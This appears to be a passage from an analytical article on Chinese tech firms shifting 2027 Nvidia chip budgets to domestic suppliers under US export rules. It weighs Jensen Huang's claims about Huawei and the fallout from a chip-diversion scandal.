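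Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by AsiaOne and based on four unnamed sources. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but is now considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Half of 30 billion yuan is more than 1.5 times Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

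This is what Huang predicted, and it supports his point that Huawei isn't the only beneficiary:

| Buyer | Where the extra money may go |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent | Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs; Huawei should remain its largest Chinese supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, while it keeps buying from Huawei and Cambricon |

Much of the money may therefore stay within the big internet companies or go to businesses they have invested in. That would help China become self-sufficient, but it would leave Huawei less to spend on its next generation of chips than the headline amounts suggest.

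The budgets also give rough evidence about d, the share of Nvidia's sales that would otherwise go to Chinese chipmakers. If Tencent moves half the money, d is about 0.5 for Tencent, measured in spending. It could be higher, since two sources said most of the money would move if Tencent lost all access to Nvidia. Measured in computing power, d is probably lower, because Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, and some of the extra money may only raise prices or buy chips that another Chinese customer would have bought.

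Some of the money that would have gone to Nvidia may not be spent at all. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Huang's critics would expect this slowdown if Chinese chips can't replace Nvidia's.

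The rule was also slowing Chinese model developers. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, warned that without overseas chips the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. "It sets everyone back in China," said Martin Lau, Tencent's president. These companies have a commercial interest in how strictly Washington enforces the rule, so they may be exaggerating. But their complaints are hard to reconcile with Huang's remark that China has "all the chips they need".

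Reuters' article quotes no Chinese official on the new budgets, but Beijing's policy on the H200 is a better guide to its position than any statement. Beijing was already withholding approval for large imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and Washington has now given Chinese companies another reason to support that aim. An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times advised readers to let the American lawmakers fuss.

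### Why the first weeks prove little

In early December, this evidence was at most about three weeks old. The internet companies had changed their plans for 2027 but hadn't decided how much money to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Operators of existing overseas data centres still had more than two months to apply for licences. If the bureau grants many licences, Tencent could return to its original budget.

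It's also hard to tell which measure the companies were responding to. Nvidia halted its H200 shipments in the same week that the rental rule took effect, and Beijing was limiting imports throughout. Reuters' sources linked the new budgets mainly to the rental rule and the wider American scrutiny of Nvidia. The halt may have had little effect on companies that had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

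A company can benefit from announcing a move to Chinese chips even if it never makes the move. The announcement pleases officials in Beijing and may persuade some people in Washington that the controls are backfiring. Deliveries in 2027 will be much better evidence than announcements. If Huawei and its rivals get more orders, Huang will have been right about demand. But he will be right that the restrictions strengthen them only if they make more or better chips than they would have otherwise, and a new factory takes years to build.

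### Whether the scandal weakens Huang's argument

Catherine Thorbecke, who wrote the Straits Times column, thinks the scandal has undone years of Huang's advocacy, "whether he was wrong or right". She writes that people used to attribute his enthusiasm for selling chips to China to ordinary self-interest, but that explanation has become "a lot murkier". Her point is mainly about whether anyone will listen to him, and it is probably correct about Washington, where a politician who repeats Huang's case now has to answer questions about Huang.

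Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project takes the opposite view, that the affair distracts from a policy that was already a mistake. The reports about Alice Huang do not change Huawei's output or Nvidia's sales. Warren disagrees with Mueller about almost everything else here, but also said that the affair was not the main question.

Megaspeed matters more to the argument than the affair does. Huang has asked Washington to trust that Nvidia can sell China some chips and keep the best ones out. That is harder to believe if Nvidia couldn't tell where a large customer's chips were going. Large-scale diversion would also mean Nvidia's chips were still reaching China during the bans, so Huawei had less of the market to itself than Huang claimed.

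Others can still check Huang's forecast that a protected market will strengthen Huawei. But they now have good reason to set aside his past assurances about smuggling, which rested mainly on his word.
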